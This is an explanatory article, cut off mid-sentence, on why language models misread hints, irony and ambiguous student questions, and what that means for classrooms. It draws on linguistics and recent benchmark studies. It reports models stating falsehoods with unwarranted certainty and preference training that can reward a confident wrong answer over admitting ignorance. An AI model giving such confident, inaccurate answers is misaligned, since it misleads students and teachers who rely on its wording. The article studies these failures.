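# Why language models misread nuance and give confident wrong answers, and what that means for classrooms

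## How does a language model turn a student's words into an answer?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, and its developers then train it further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Students use them for explanations, practice and help with homework, and some teachers use them to draft feedback or mark students' work.

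Two kinds of error matter in the classroom. The model can misread a student's message and answer a meaning the student did not intend. It can also hallucinate, which means presenting a plausible falsehood as fact, in wording just as firm as when the answer is right. The same process produces both errors, and one short message can show how it works.

Suppose a student has worked out the first three powers of −2 on paper and got −2, 4 and −8. The student has been asking a chat assistant about (−2)³ and now types, "Why is it negative again?"

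The word "again" gives this question two readings. One is "remind me why it is negative". The linguists Sauerland and Yatsushiro (2017), in *Remind-Me Presuppositions and Speech-Act Decomposition*, argued that questions of this kind, such as "What is your name again?", presuppose something about the past. Trinh (2019), in *A tense question*, restates the condition as a requirement that some earlier event made the complete answer common knowledge between the speakers. Without such an event, the question has no meaning. So on this reading, the student once knew the explanation and has forgotten it.

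The message can also mean "why has it turned negative a second time?" This reading presupposes that there was a minus sign, it went away, and now it is back. The ambiguity seems to depend on the message being a question. Sauerland observed in *Decomposing Questions Acts* that the German word for "again" has a reading in questions that is missing from the matching statement, and English looks similar. The statement "It's negative again" means that the minus sign is back and can't be a request for a reminder.

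The right reply depends on which reading is correct. A student who needs a reminder of the rule should be told that two of the three minus signs cancel and the third leaves the product negative, while a student who noticed the minus sign coming back should be told that every further multiplication by −2 flips the sign.

### From typed message to reply

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) breaks the process into eight steps. The chat program first assembles a prompt, and the student's five words are a small part of it. The program puts two things in front of them: any earlier turns of the conversation, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the student normally never sees. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of words and word-parts long.

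The program then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token an index number. It usually keeps common English words whole but tends to split words in other languages into smaller pieces. For example, the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens.

Next, the model replaces each index number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token as a point in space. Tokens with related meanings lie near each other, so "sweet" is close to "honey" and far from "soup". At this stage, "it" has the same embedding in every message. The layers of the neural network then mix in information from the surrounding tokens, until the numbers for "it" also reflect what "it" refers to. Jurafsky and Martin describe attention heads, components of the network that connect a later mention of something to an earlier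 mention of the same thing. In the student's chat, attention heads should connect "it" to −8.

"Again" goes through the same layers, but the chat contains much less to connect it to. The chat doesn't show whether anybody has explained the sign before, and it doesn't include the 4 that came between the two negative numbers, which is only on paper.

The network uses its final layer to compute a probability for each token that could come next. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", the token "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" has 0.33 and "your" has 0.15. The program picks either the most probable token or, depending on a setting called temperature, a somewhat less probable one. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The program repeats these steps until the model produces a marker for the end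 of the reply.

This loop contains no separate step that settles what the student meant. In an invented example, "Because" has a probability of 0.5 as the first word of the reply, "Remember" 0.2, and "Do", as in "Do you mean…", 0.03. If the program happens to draw "Remember", the most likely next words are those that suit a reminder, so a random draw has largely determined which reading the reply follows. A classmate who types the same five words may get a reply that follows the other reading.

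Many current models work through a problem in writing before they reply, and they can use this step to compare the two readings. This helps, but the model generates that writing from the same prompt, also as a string of tokens, so it cannot recover a fact that the prompt leaves out. The token probabilities also do not measure truth, because a token can be a very likely continuation of a wrong explanation.

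### What training rewards

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, which training sets in two phases.

In pretraining, developers have the model predict each token in a large body of text from the tokens before it. After a wrong guess, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the right token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. A model picks up a good deal of knowledge this way, because predicting the token after "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic. But training rewards the model for matching the text, whether the text states a fact or repeats a common mistake.

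Pretraining teaches a model only to continue text, so it does not produce an assistant on its own. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on GPT, OpenAI's family of models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Newer models do the same at this stage. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares two versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, on a message from someone overwhelmed by work. The version that has only been pretrained continues the message. Given "Why is it negative again?", such a model might well produce three more homework questions.

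The rest comes from post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. Instruction tuning trains the model to predict a good response to each of tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions. In preference alignment, a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes that response more probable. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, describes instruction tuning as aiming at a curated answer and preference alignment as aiming at a ranking. The last stage rewards the model for correct answers to tasks that can be checked, such as mathematics problems.

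In a preference pair, the response marked as better can be false. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt asks what malaria is. The chosen response defines it, and the rejected one admits to not knowing. That choice is reasonable, but it hints at how training can favour a guess over an admission of ignorance. In another pair, the prompt asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected response is just "Yes", and the chosen one falsely claims that Americans call all processed, bottled foods "smoothies".

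Checkable tasks make the reward depend on correctness again, at least for the final answer. They help less with the student with the minus sign. The textbook's sample problem is to work out how much birdseed someone needs for three months, and it includes all the information needed. A model can earn full reward on thousands of such problems, and become very good at computing (−2)³, without any practice in working out which question someone meant by a vague message.

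### What a teacher has to go on

A teacher standing at the student's desk hears the same five words, but also hears the student's tone and sees their face and their work. Heavy stress on "again" suggests that the sign has come back, while a quick, unstressed "again" sounds like a request for a reminder. The student may look puzzled by a pattern or embarrassed at having forgotten something. A row of −2, 4, −8 on the page points to the first meaning, and a lone −8 points to the second.

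A teacher also knows what last week's lesson covered. If the class has never studied the sign rule, the student is unlikely to be asking for a reminder of it, and the teacher can rule out that reading without noticing it was possible.

Linguists use the term common ground for what the people in a conversation mutually understand. People repair it as they talk. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, someone asks for "the box" in a room with two boxes, and the natural reply is "Which one?" A language model's only evidence about a particular student is what is in the prompt. Its parameters do not change during a chat, so nothing carries over from last week's conversation unless the product saved notes and added them to the new prompt. Students and teachers can supply some of the missing context by photographing the page or pasting in the lesson plan, but a typed chat still leaves out tone of voice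 and facial expressions.

### Where a reply can go wrong

Missing context leads most directly to misreading, but a reply can also fail in three other ways. These failures are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies.

When the model misreads the message, its reply may be entirely true and still not answer the question. The student wanted to know why the minus sign came back and got a correct reminder of how to multiply negative numbers. More facts would not have helped, but asking the student a question or looking at the page might have.

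The model may instead lack the knowledge. Current models have seen the sign rule many times in training, but they may not know a class's own name for it. Suppose a class calls the rule "the pairing trick", and a student asks why the pairing trick makes it negative again. If that name was never in the training text or the prompt, the model has no information about what it means, and a fluent description of some other trick would be a hallucination. The remedy is to give the model a source, such as the teacher's notes.

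A model's reasoning can fail even when it interprets the question correctly and uses the right rule. Suppose the student moves on to (−2)⁵ × (−3)³. The reply correctly states that an odd number of negative factors gives a negative product, but it counts only the five from (−2)⁵, leaves out the three from (−3)³, and gives a negative answer. There are eight negative factors, so the product is positive, 864. Checking the steps or using a calculator catches the error.

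The remaining failure is unjustified confidence. Jurafsky and Martin note that models use words like "definitely" even when they are wrong. They also describe models as poorly calibrated, meaning that stated confidence does not match how often the answers are right. If a model were well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gave at 90% confidence would be correct, and a student could use its wording to decide which answers to check.

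One wrong reply can combine several of these problems. Suppose the student asks about the pattern in −2, 4, −8 and the model replies, "Just a reminder: a negative number raised to any power is always negative." The model has misread the question as a request for a reminder. Its rule is false, as the 4 on the student's own page shows, but the word "always" presents it as certain. Correcting the rule would still leave the student's question unanswered, which is easy to overlook when the false rule is the most visible mistake.

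### Hard theorems and easy questions in late 2026

Newer, stronger systems make such slips too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the contrast between recent results in mathematics and the simple questions that the same generation of models still gets wrong. The results it lists include AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

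Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Questions in the same family differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

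Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to get every version of a question right, every time. They reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't do so consistently.

The mistakes cluster in particular families of questions. If they were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right (four versions, four tries each) only about 61% of the time, and the real figure is much higher. For a student, this means that most easy questions are safe, but asking again or rephrasing is a weak check on the ones that are not.

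These results also come from the best models. The top score for consistency was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest score among a dozen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic was 18.6%. A free or low-cost classroom assistant may well run on a model below the top tier.

These figures are not error rates for homework, because the exam targets known weaknesses. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had already answered incorrectly. On written trick questions, the gap between models and people has largely closed. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Its human score is 83.7%, based on only nine people. Its makers had stated that people outperform every model they tested, listing Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed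 that statement out.

Pictures are harder for a language model than text. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. Extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with images than with text. This matters for the student with the minus sign, because a photograph of the page is the simplest way to show the model the missing 4, but it only works if the model reads the photograph correctly.

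## Which implied meanings do models miss?

The question "Why is it negative again?" has two possible meanings, and its words can express either one. Often, though, a speaker means something the words don't express. When a teacher asks, "Will you finish the essay tonight?" and a student answers, "I've got football until nine," the student means no. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) introduced the term implicature for a meaning that a speaker suggests without stating.

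Classroom talk is full of implicatures. "Oh good, another worksheet" is usually ironic. "Could you look at question 4?" is an indirect request, like "Could you close the door?", the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice*. In both cases, the speaker wants the listener to act, not answer "yes". Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, use "I don't know how to start this assignment" as an example of a statement that hints at a request for guidance. A chat assistant that offers only sympathy has missed that request.

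### How a listener works out a hint

Grice's explanation starts from the idea that people who talk to each other usually share some purpose, and each expects the other's remarks to serve it. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and sorted the more specific expectations, or maxims, into four groups. Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear, brief and orderly. Similar expectations hold outside conversation. If you are mending a car and need four screws, you expect your helper to hand you four, not two or six.

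The teacher uses the maxim of Relation to infer "no" from the reply about football. The reply looks off topic, but if the student is cooperating, it must bear on the essay somehow, and the obvious link is that football leaves no time to write. Irony works through what Grice called flouting a maxim, or breaking it so openly that the listener is bound to notice. When a student with their head on the desk says "Oh good, another worksheet", they clearly aren't trying to deceive anyone, so the teacher looks for something they could sensibly mean and settles on the opposite of the words.

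A speaker can take an implicature back. A student who says "I understood some of it" suggests "not all of it", but can add "in fact, all of it" without contradiction. Context can also change what the same words suggest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, Fred asks whether Gina knows if all athletes smoke, and she answers that some do, which suggests that she doesn't know about the rest. A student who says they "understood some of it" may likewise not know whether they understood the rest.

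The encyclopedia also lists objections to Grice's theory. Its principles predict implicatures that nobody draws, can conflict with each other, and often fail to single out one meaning. Speakers have aims other than giving information, such as being polite.

### A worked case: "I understood some of it"

The Rational Speech Acts model expresses Grice's reasoning mathematically. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes its three layers. A literal listener knows only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind. A pragmatic listener infers what the speaker meant from that choice of words.

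Suppose a student understood either all of a lesson or only some of it, and the teacher starts out thinking these equally likely. The student can say "I understood all of it" or "I understood some of it", and says the second.

The literal listener keeps every state in which the words are true. In logic, "some" is still true when "all" is, so after hearing "some" this listener gives each state a probability of 1/2. After hearing "all", it gives a probability of 1 to the state in which the student understood everything.

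The speaker in state *s* chooses an utterance *u* with a probability proportional to

exp(α × (log L₀(*s* | *u*) − C(*u*))).

Here L₀(*s* | *u*) is the literal listener's belief in *s* after hearing *u*, C(*u*) is the cost of saying *u*, and α sets how strictly the speaker favors the best option. With α = 1 and no costs, the speaker chooses in proportion to L₀. A student who understood only part of the lesson can truthfully say only "some", so they always say it. A student who understood everything can say "some", which has a weight of 1/2, or "all", which has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 1/3 for "some" and 2/3 for "all".

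The teacher, as the pragmatic listener, multiplies the starting belief in each state by the chance that the student would say "some" in that state. This gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for "not all" and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for "all". Dividing each by their sum, 2/3, gives a final belief of 3/4 in "not all" and 1/4 in "all".

| | Some but not all | All |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
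| Chance that the student says "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Teacher's belief after "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

So the teacher ends up 75% sure that the student missed something, although the words alone made both possibilities equally likely. If the student is more careful about choosing the most informative word (α = 2), the figure rises to about 83%. If instead the student finds it embarrassing to claim full understanding, "all" carries a penalty, and a penalty of log 2 lowers the figure to about 67%.

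The starting belief matters most. If a teacher who knows the student well starts out 90% sure that the student understood everything, the hint raises the probability of "not all" from 10% to only 25%. The teacher still thinks the student probably understood everything. A language model that sees only one typed line has no such starting belief.

### Why a model might miss the meaning

Researchers have proposed several causes, one of which is the training text. Arai and Ren (2026) point out in *DRInQ* that writing rarely records how a listener got from the words to the intended meaning. A novel may contain "Oh good, another worksheet" and the teacher's sigh, but seldom explains the reasoning that connects them.

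Post-training on tasks with checkable answers does not easily fill this gap. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *PRAGREST* that the right reading of a hint depends on the speaker's goals and on social expectations, so software cannot check it the way it checks a sum.

Typed text also leaves out tone of voice, which speakers often use to mark irony, and much of the setting. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much the setting matters for interpreting indirect and playful comments on Chinese social media. Eight models chose the right one of five interpretations 68.7% of the time when they saw the original post and the earlier replies, but 29.6% of the time when they saw only the comment. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

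Models may also lean towards literal readings. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, suggest that models favour a literal interpretation because its meaning overlaps so much with what the speaker said. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, call the tendency a "decontextualization bias" and attribute it to models not learning language in real situations.

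These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies isolates a cause. Models do learn a good deal about implied meaning from text. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a party game in which one player gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100. On a scale from hot to cold, for instance, the clue "early winter" stood for 70, and people's guesses averaged 76. The largest models came close to human accuracy with a plain prompt and no special training.

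### Taking the words literally

PILAPS, published in November 2026, has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. The items include short scenarios written for testing, brief exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no, and longer dialogues from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *My Own Swordsman*. Cao and colleagues tested eight models. The best, Gemini-3.5-Flash, averaged 93% in both languages, while the small model Llama-3.2-3B averaged 51% in English.

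In the short English scenarios, the eight models averaged 87% on indirect requests and similar remarks, but 66% on irony and 61% on choosing the funny ending to a joke. This suggests that even a weaker model will usually understand a request like "Could you look at question 4?", but that models often misread sarcasm.

All eight models did worse on the television dialogue than on short scenarios of the same kinds. Ten native speakers of each language also answered the dialogue items, and the strongest model did better than they did on all three English tasks:

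| English television dialogue | Gemini-3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3.3-70B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 78% | 62% | 27% | 66% |
| Irony | 95% | 85% | 48% | 85% |
| Hints that flout a maxim | 87% | 65% | 47% | 79% |

In Chinese, Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the native speakers on humour and irony and came within a point of them on hints. Its humour score may be partly due to memory, because the right answer is the original punchline, although Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes. However, they also switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so students who leave it on may get better results than these scores suggest.

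When the models were wrong, they had usually taken the words literally. Literal readings made up 79% of their errors in the short English scenarios. People make this mistake too, but it accounts for a smaller share of their errors. On irony in the English dialogue, the share was 54% for models and 45% for people. The difference was far larger in Chinese, at 76% against 15%, but the Chinese figure for people is based on only about 20 wrong answers.

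Morosi and colleagues looked at a narrower kind of implied meaning, in sentences with "if". When a teacher says, "If you finish the worksheet, you can start the project," students hear "only if you finish it". But when the teacher says, "If you get stuck, there are hints on page 40," students understand that the hints are there either way. Linguists call this second type of sentence a biscuit conditional. In strict logic, neither sentence implies "only if", because an "if" sentence does not settle what happens when its condition is false.

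The researchers tested 313 people and 25 models on conditional sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. In more than 88% of such cases, people concluded that Paul got no money. In another item, Mary says that there is pizza in the oven if John is hungry, and John isn't hungry. In 57% of such cases, people concluded that there was pizza.

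Most models applied one rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed strict logic. Eight others read every "if" as "only if", which is right for sentences like the one about the lawn but wrong for those like the one about the pizza. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave the expected answer to 97% of the first kind and 17% of the second. Models trained for reasoning did no better than others.

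The scoring accepted only the target inference, so models lost points for answers that were correct in strict logic. People also missed the target in more than four out of ten biscuit conditionals. The tests date from October and November 2025, so they do not cover the newest models. Still, they show a real difference in flexibility, because people adjusted their reading to the sentence and most of the models did not.

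### Reading too much in

A model can also find a meaning the speaker never suggested. DRInQ, published in May 2026, tests for this by putting the same question in different situations. "Have you done your homework?" is an order to stop playing when a stern father says it to a daughter who is gaming. When a panicked student asks classmates, it means the student hasn't finished. When a teaching assistant asks it just after noticing that they posted the wrong assignment, it expresses regret.

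Each item gives a question, a short context and five possible meanings. Each wrong answer would fit the same question in another situation. Arai and Ren started with 30 everyday questions and used GPT-4o to expand them to 300 and to write the contexts and meanings. They showed the items to 62 people and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five chose the same answer. They picked 400 hard items from these to compare models.

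OpenAI's o3 did best of the twelve models on the hard items, with 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 64%, GPT-5 62% and the small GPT-5-Nano 45%. People averaged 88%. These figures come from the paper's results table. In the introduction, GPT-4o is the best model, with 76%, and people score 89%, but the table lists GPT-4o at 62%. Asking the models to explain their choice before answering made little difference.

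Arai and Ren's choice of items widens the gap between models and people. They picked the hard items partly because models disagreed with people on them, or because people preferred a different meaning from the one GPT-4o wrote the context for. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full dataset. The selection also favours people, because they kept an item only if at least 80% of people agreed on the answer. The 21-point gap therefore measures performance on a set of known disagreements and is weak evidence of how often a model misreads ordinary questions.

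Arai and Ren describe two types of error. In the first, the model attributes bad intent to the speaker. For example, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In the second, the model gives too much weight to one detail. For example, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a request to lower the volume, but the model interpreted it as an apology because of the sheepish expression.

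Either error could affect a student who pastes a teacher's comment into a model and asks what it means. "Did you check the second paragraph?" probably means the teacher wants the student to check it. A model that wrongly interprets the question as annoyance could upset the student and distract them from the correction.

Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat hostile remarks as kinder than they are. In September 2026, Hong and colleagues published a test with 4,735 questions about real comments. One comment sneered at a news story about a person with Down syndrome becoming a lawyer, and DeepSeek rewrote it as praise for the achievement. GPT took another comment, a light joke about a visa advert, for a serious moral criticism. A student who asks whether a classmate's message was a joke or an insult needs the model to avoid both mistakes.

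Leading models of 2026 scored lower on this test than one might expect. People got 90.8% on a random sample of 300 questions. Among the models, the small Qwen 3.5 9B scored highest at 81.4%, while GPT 5.5 scored 63.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.7%. Some of this gap probably comes from the questions. Each model answered questions that other models had written and people had checked, and GPT 5.5 got 97% on its own questions but a much lower score on the others'. On the 343 questions that human reviewers had revised, people's accuracy fell to 64%, and no model reached 40%.

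Models can also be too sure of an interpretation that is roughly right. In the number-guessing game, Qiu and colleagues found that people's guesses for a clue varied widely, while a model's guesses were close together, even when its average was near the human one. If a student types "I sort of get it", one teacher may think the student has a small gap in understanding and another may think the gap is serious. A model may settle on one of these readings and ignore the other. It could ask what the student meant, but models often answer unclear questions without asking for clarification.

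### What prompting and training improve

Instructions help weaker models most. Arai and Ren tried three prompts, which told the model not to assume more than the context supports, to interpret the speaker charitably, or to consider the question, the context and the speaker's intent in turn. The last prompt helped most. On the full dataset, their prompts raised GPT-5-Nano's score from 41% to 73% and GPT-5-Mini's from 71% to 81%, while the larger models gained little or nothing. The charitable prompt might also encourage a model to soften a remark that really was unkind.

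Cao and colleagues also compared two instructions, one to think step by step and one to think about what the speaker believes and intends. Thinking about the speaker raised accuracy in English from 67% to 71% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 81% to 85% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Gemini-3.5-Flash fell from 93% to 92%. The speaker instruction also reduced the share of errors that were literal readings, while general step-by-step reasoning slightly increased it. Some of the remaining errors shifted from literal readings to other wrong readings, so a model that avoids the literal meaning may still miss the intended one.

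Hota and Jokinen tested a more direct remedy by telling the model what kind of response the user wanted. They wrote 30 messages that implied a wish for information, guidance or an emotional response. When the prompt included a short definition of the right category, 84 participants rated the replies as more relevant and better overall. The models were GPT-4o and older or smaller ones. The researchers supplied the category, so these ratings don't show that a model can identify the user's intent unaided. People did not always agree on the category, but when GPT-4o had to choose it, the model matched the most common human choice on 26 of the 30 messages. GPT-3.5 matched it on 10.

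Training can teach a language model to make the comparison from the Rational Speech Acts model. Park and colleagues had models write their own practice problems and reason about what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. For "I understood some of it", that means noticing that a student who understood everything would probably have said so. The researchers then trained each model on its own successful reasoning and rewarded it for answers that it judged correct. They used no human-labelled examples or stronger teacher model.

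The trained Qwen3-14B scored within one percentage point of people on three tests of implied meaning. On the test that asks whether an indirect reply means yes or no, its score rose from 82.7% to 86.5%, compared with 86.2% for people. Its mathematics scores barely changed. A second version, trained the same way but without the comparison to other things the speaker could have said, also improved. It scored about four points lower than the first version on the test of indirect references. On the other two tests it scored only one or two points lower, a difference within the margin of error.

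On a test of several kinds of implied meaning, the training reduced literal errors from 30 to 15 and missed intentions from 40 to 22. It did not reduce over-reading, in which a model makes inferences that the context does not support.

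## Why do models answer an unclear question instead of asking what was meant?

A teacher who can't tell which of two things a student means can simply ask. A chat assistant can do the same, because a question is just another string of tokens, but most assistants rarely do it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sorted unclear questions into six types. Each has an equivalent at school:

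| What is unclear | A student's question | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How many countries are in the EU? | 28 in 2015, 27 in 2021 |
| Identity (a shared name) | Why was Cromwell important? | Thomas, Henry VIII's minister, or Oliver, who ruled after the English Civil War |
| Version | Who plays Juliet in the film? | The 1968 film or the 1996 film |
| Scope | When was the Russian Revolution? | All of 1917, or only the events of February or October |
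| Wording | What is the difference between 8 and 5? | 3, or "one is even and the other is odd" |
| Place | When is the longest day of the year? | June in Britain, December in Australia |

A question can belong to more than one type. "Why is it negative again?" is unclear in its wording.

Suppose a student revising the English Civil War asks why Cromwell was important, and the model explains how Thomas Cromwell helped Henry VIII break with Rome. The explanation may be correct, but the student was asking about Oliver Cromwell. Because the surname matches, a student new to the topic may copy the answer into an essay about a war fought a century later. If the reply had opened with "Assuming you mean Thomas Cromwell", the student would have had a chance to correct it.

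Models tend to pick the best-known reading of an unclear question. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists typical wrong guesses, such as assuming the United States when the user meant the United Kingdom, or a film when the user meant a radio programme. Some replies also dropped details the user had given, such as "second win" or "as of 2017".

### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

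Su and Cardie tested whether models miss the ambiguity in a question or notice it and answer anyway. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries that human annotators had checked for multiple answers. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, averaging about four readings each. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

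Six of the ten show the range:

| Model | Called an ambiguous question ambiguous | Called a clear question ambiguous | Asked about an ambiguous question | Asked about a clear question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
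| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. But when asked to answer them, seven of the ten answered more than 95%, and none of the ten asked for clarification more than 5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked just as often about clear questions, so ambiguity doesn't seem to have prompted it to ask.

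Models do recognise ambiguity more often than they ask about it, but they are worse at recognising it than they first appear. GPT-4o caught 80% of the ambiguous questions partly because it called most of the clear ones ambiguous too. Each model's average accuracy across the two kinds of question was between 51% and 62%, and flipping a coin would give 50%. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would therefore ask students about many questions that were already clear. The models also attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to scope less often, which suggests they are more likely to miss the ambiguity in a question like "When was the Russian Revolution?"

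Su and Cardie then repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages added to the prompt. The passages made answers more accurate, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o also became less likely to call a question ambiguous, whether it was or not. The passages may signal that the question has an answer, although GPT-3.5 Turbo changed in the opposite direction. A student who uploads a textbook chapter could therefore get more accurate answers but be asked fewer clarifying questions.

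These models all date from 2025 or earlier. They were prompted to answer the question, which may partly explain why they tended not to ask what was meant.

### What training might have to do with it

Su and Cardie blame post-training, which rewards replies that human raters find helpful. If raters prefer answers to questions, a model learns to answer, even when it would call the question ambiguous if asked. This explanation is plausible, but their study doesn't test it, because they didn't train a model or compare one before and after post-training.

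*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives one reason models answer unclear questions. Raters usually judge a reply without seeing what follows it. A confident answer looks complete at that point, while the value of a clarifying question appears only a turn later. Scoring that rewards guessing may also push models to answer rather than ask.

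To test part of this idea, the researchers changed what the preference labels measured. A small model proposed several clarifying questions. Simulated users replied to them, one user for each known reading of the original question, and the model then answered each user. Training favoured the clarifying question that led the most users to the answer they expected. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with labels from a reward model that had learned from ordinary one-turn preferences.

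Judging questions by their outcome worked better on all three models tested, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Scores for how well the final answers matched the expected ones rose by about 4 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. Llama 2's score rose from 28.3 to 32.8.

However, the models in this comparison always asked a question before they answered, so the result shows that one-turn ratings are poor at picking out useful questions, but not that they stop models from asking. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites more direct evidence from earlier work, in which training on human preferences was correlated with fewer attempts at follow-up questions.

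### Do newer models ask?

Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft tested two models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In their prompt for factual questions, they allowed the model to ask clarifying questions and included an example, but they didn't warn it that the questions were ambiguous. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, corrected the model's wrong assumptions and answered its relevant questions.

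Both models still tended to answer straight away. On questions from AmbigQA, only 31% of Claude's conversations and 32% of GPT-5.4's were free of wrong assumptions and of repeated or irrelevant questions. The study's design explains much of why these figures are so low. The researchers ran 1,142 questions once for each reading, 3,649 times in all, so a model that always went straight to one valid reading would satisfy the user 31% of the time. The figures suggest that both models did roughly that. They don't measure how often a real student gets an answer to the wrong reading, because real students don't choose among the readings equally often.

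Telling GPT-5.4 to always clarify cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and the model repeated itself almost twice per conversation. The share of trouble-free conversations fell to 25%. A more careful prompt raised it to 39%, with hardly any extra turns. Among other things, it told the model to ask only when the choice of reading changes the outcome, not to assume the most familiar reading, to put all its questions in one message, and to accept the user's reply without asking for confirmation. A teacher could give a classroom assistant similar rules, though the study didn't test them on students.

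Agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, ask more readily when missing information stops them from working. In *AM-Bench* (2026), one agent asked which company's transactions to find and where to save the results. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers removed details from tasks and gave agents a tool for contacting the user. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three tries 47% of the time without the tool, 78% with it, and 100% when given the full instructions.

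Letting models ask questions doesn't always help. *FinInteract* (2026) tested twelve models on ambiguous questions about company finances, and being able to ask the user questions improved accuracy only for GPT-5 and Gemini. One model kept asking open-ended questions when the test allowed only yes-or-no ones. In 35% of its conversations, it was still asking when it ran out of turns.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

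People also let a lot of ambiguity pass. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in the game Minecraft. The instructions contained 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the previous one", and only one of these was even close to the subject of a later clarifying question. Builders usually went ahead and then checked with "like that?" They did ask about the task itself, such as which colour of block to use, and 77% of the conversations contained at least one clarifying question.

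The language models in this study asked about the unclear phrases somewhat more than people did. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about 5 of the 16 phrases that referred to objects in the game, and the human builders asked about none. But the models' instructions required them to ask a question whenever something was unclear, and the people had no such rule, so the comparison is hardly fair.

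Guessing makes sense in Minecraft because the instructor sees a misplaced block and says so. In general, asking is worth it when

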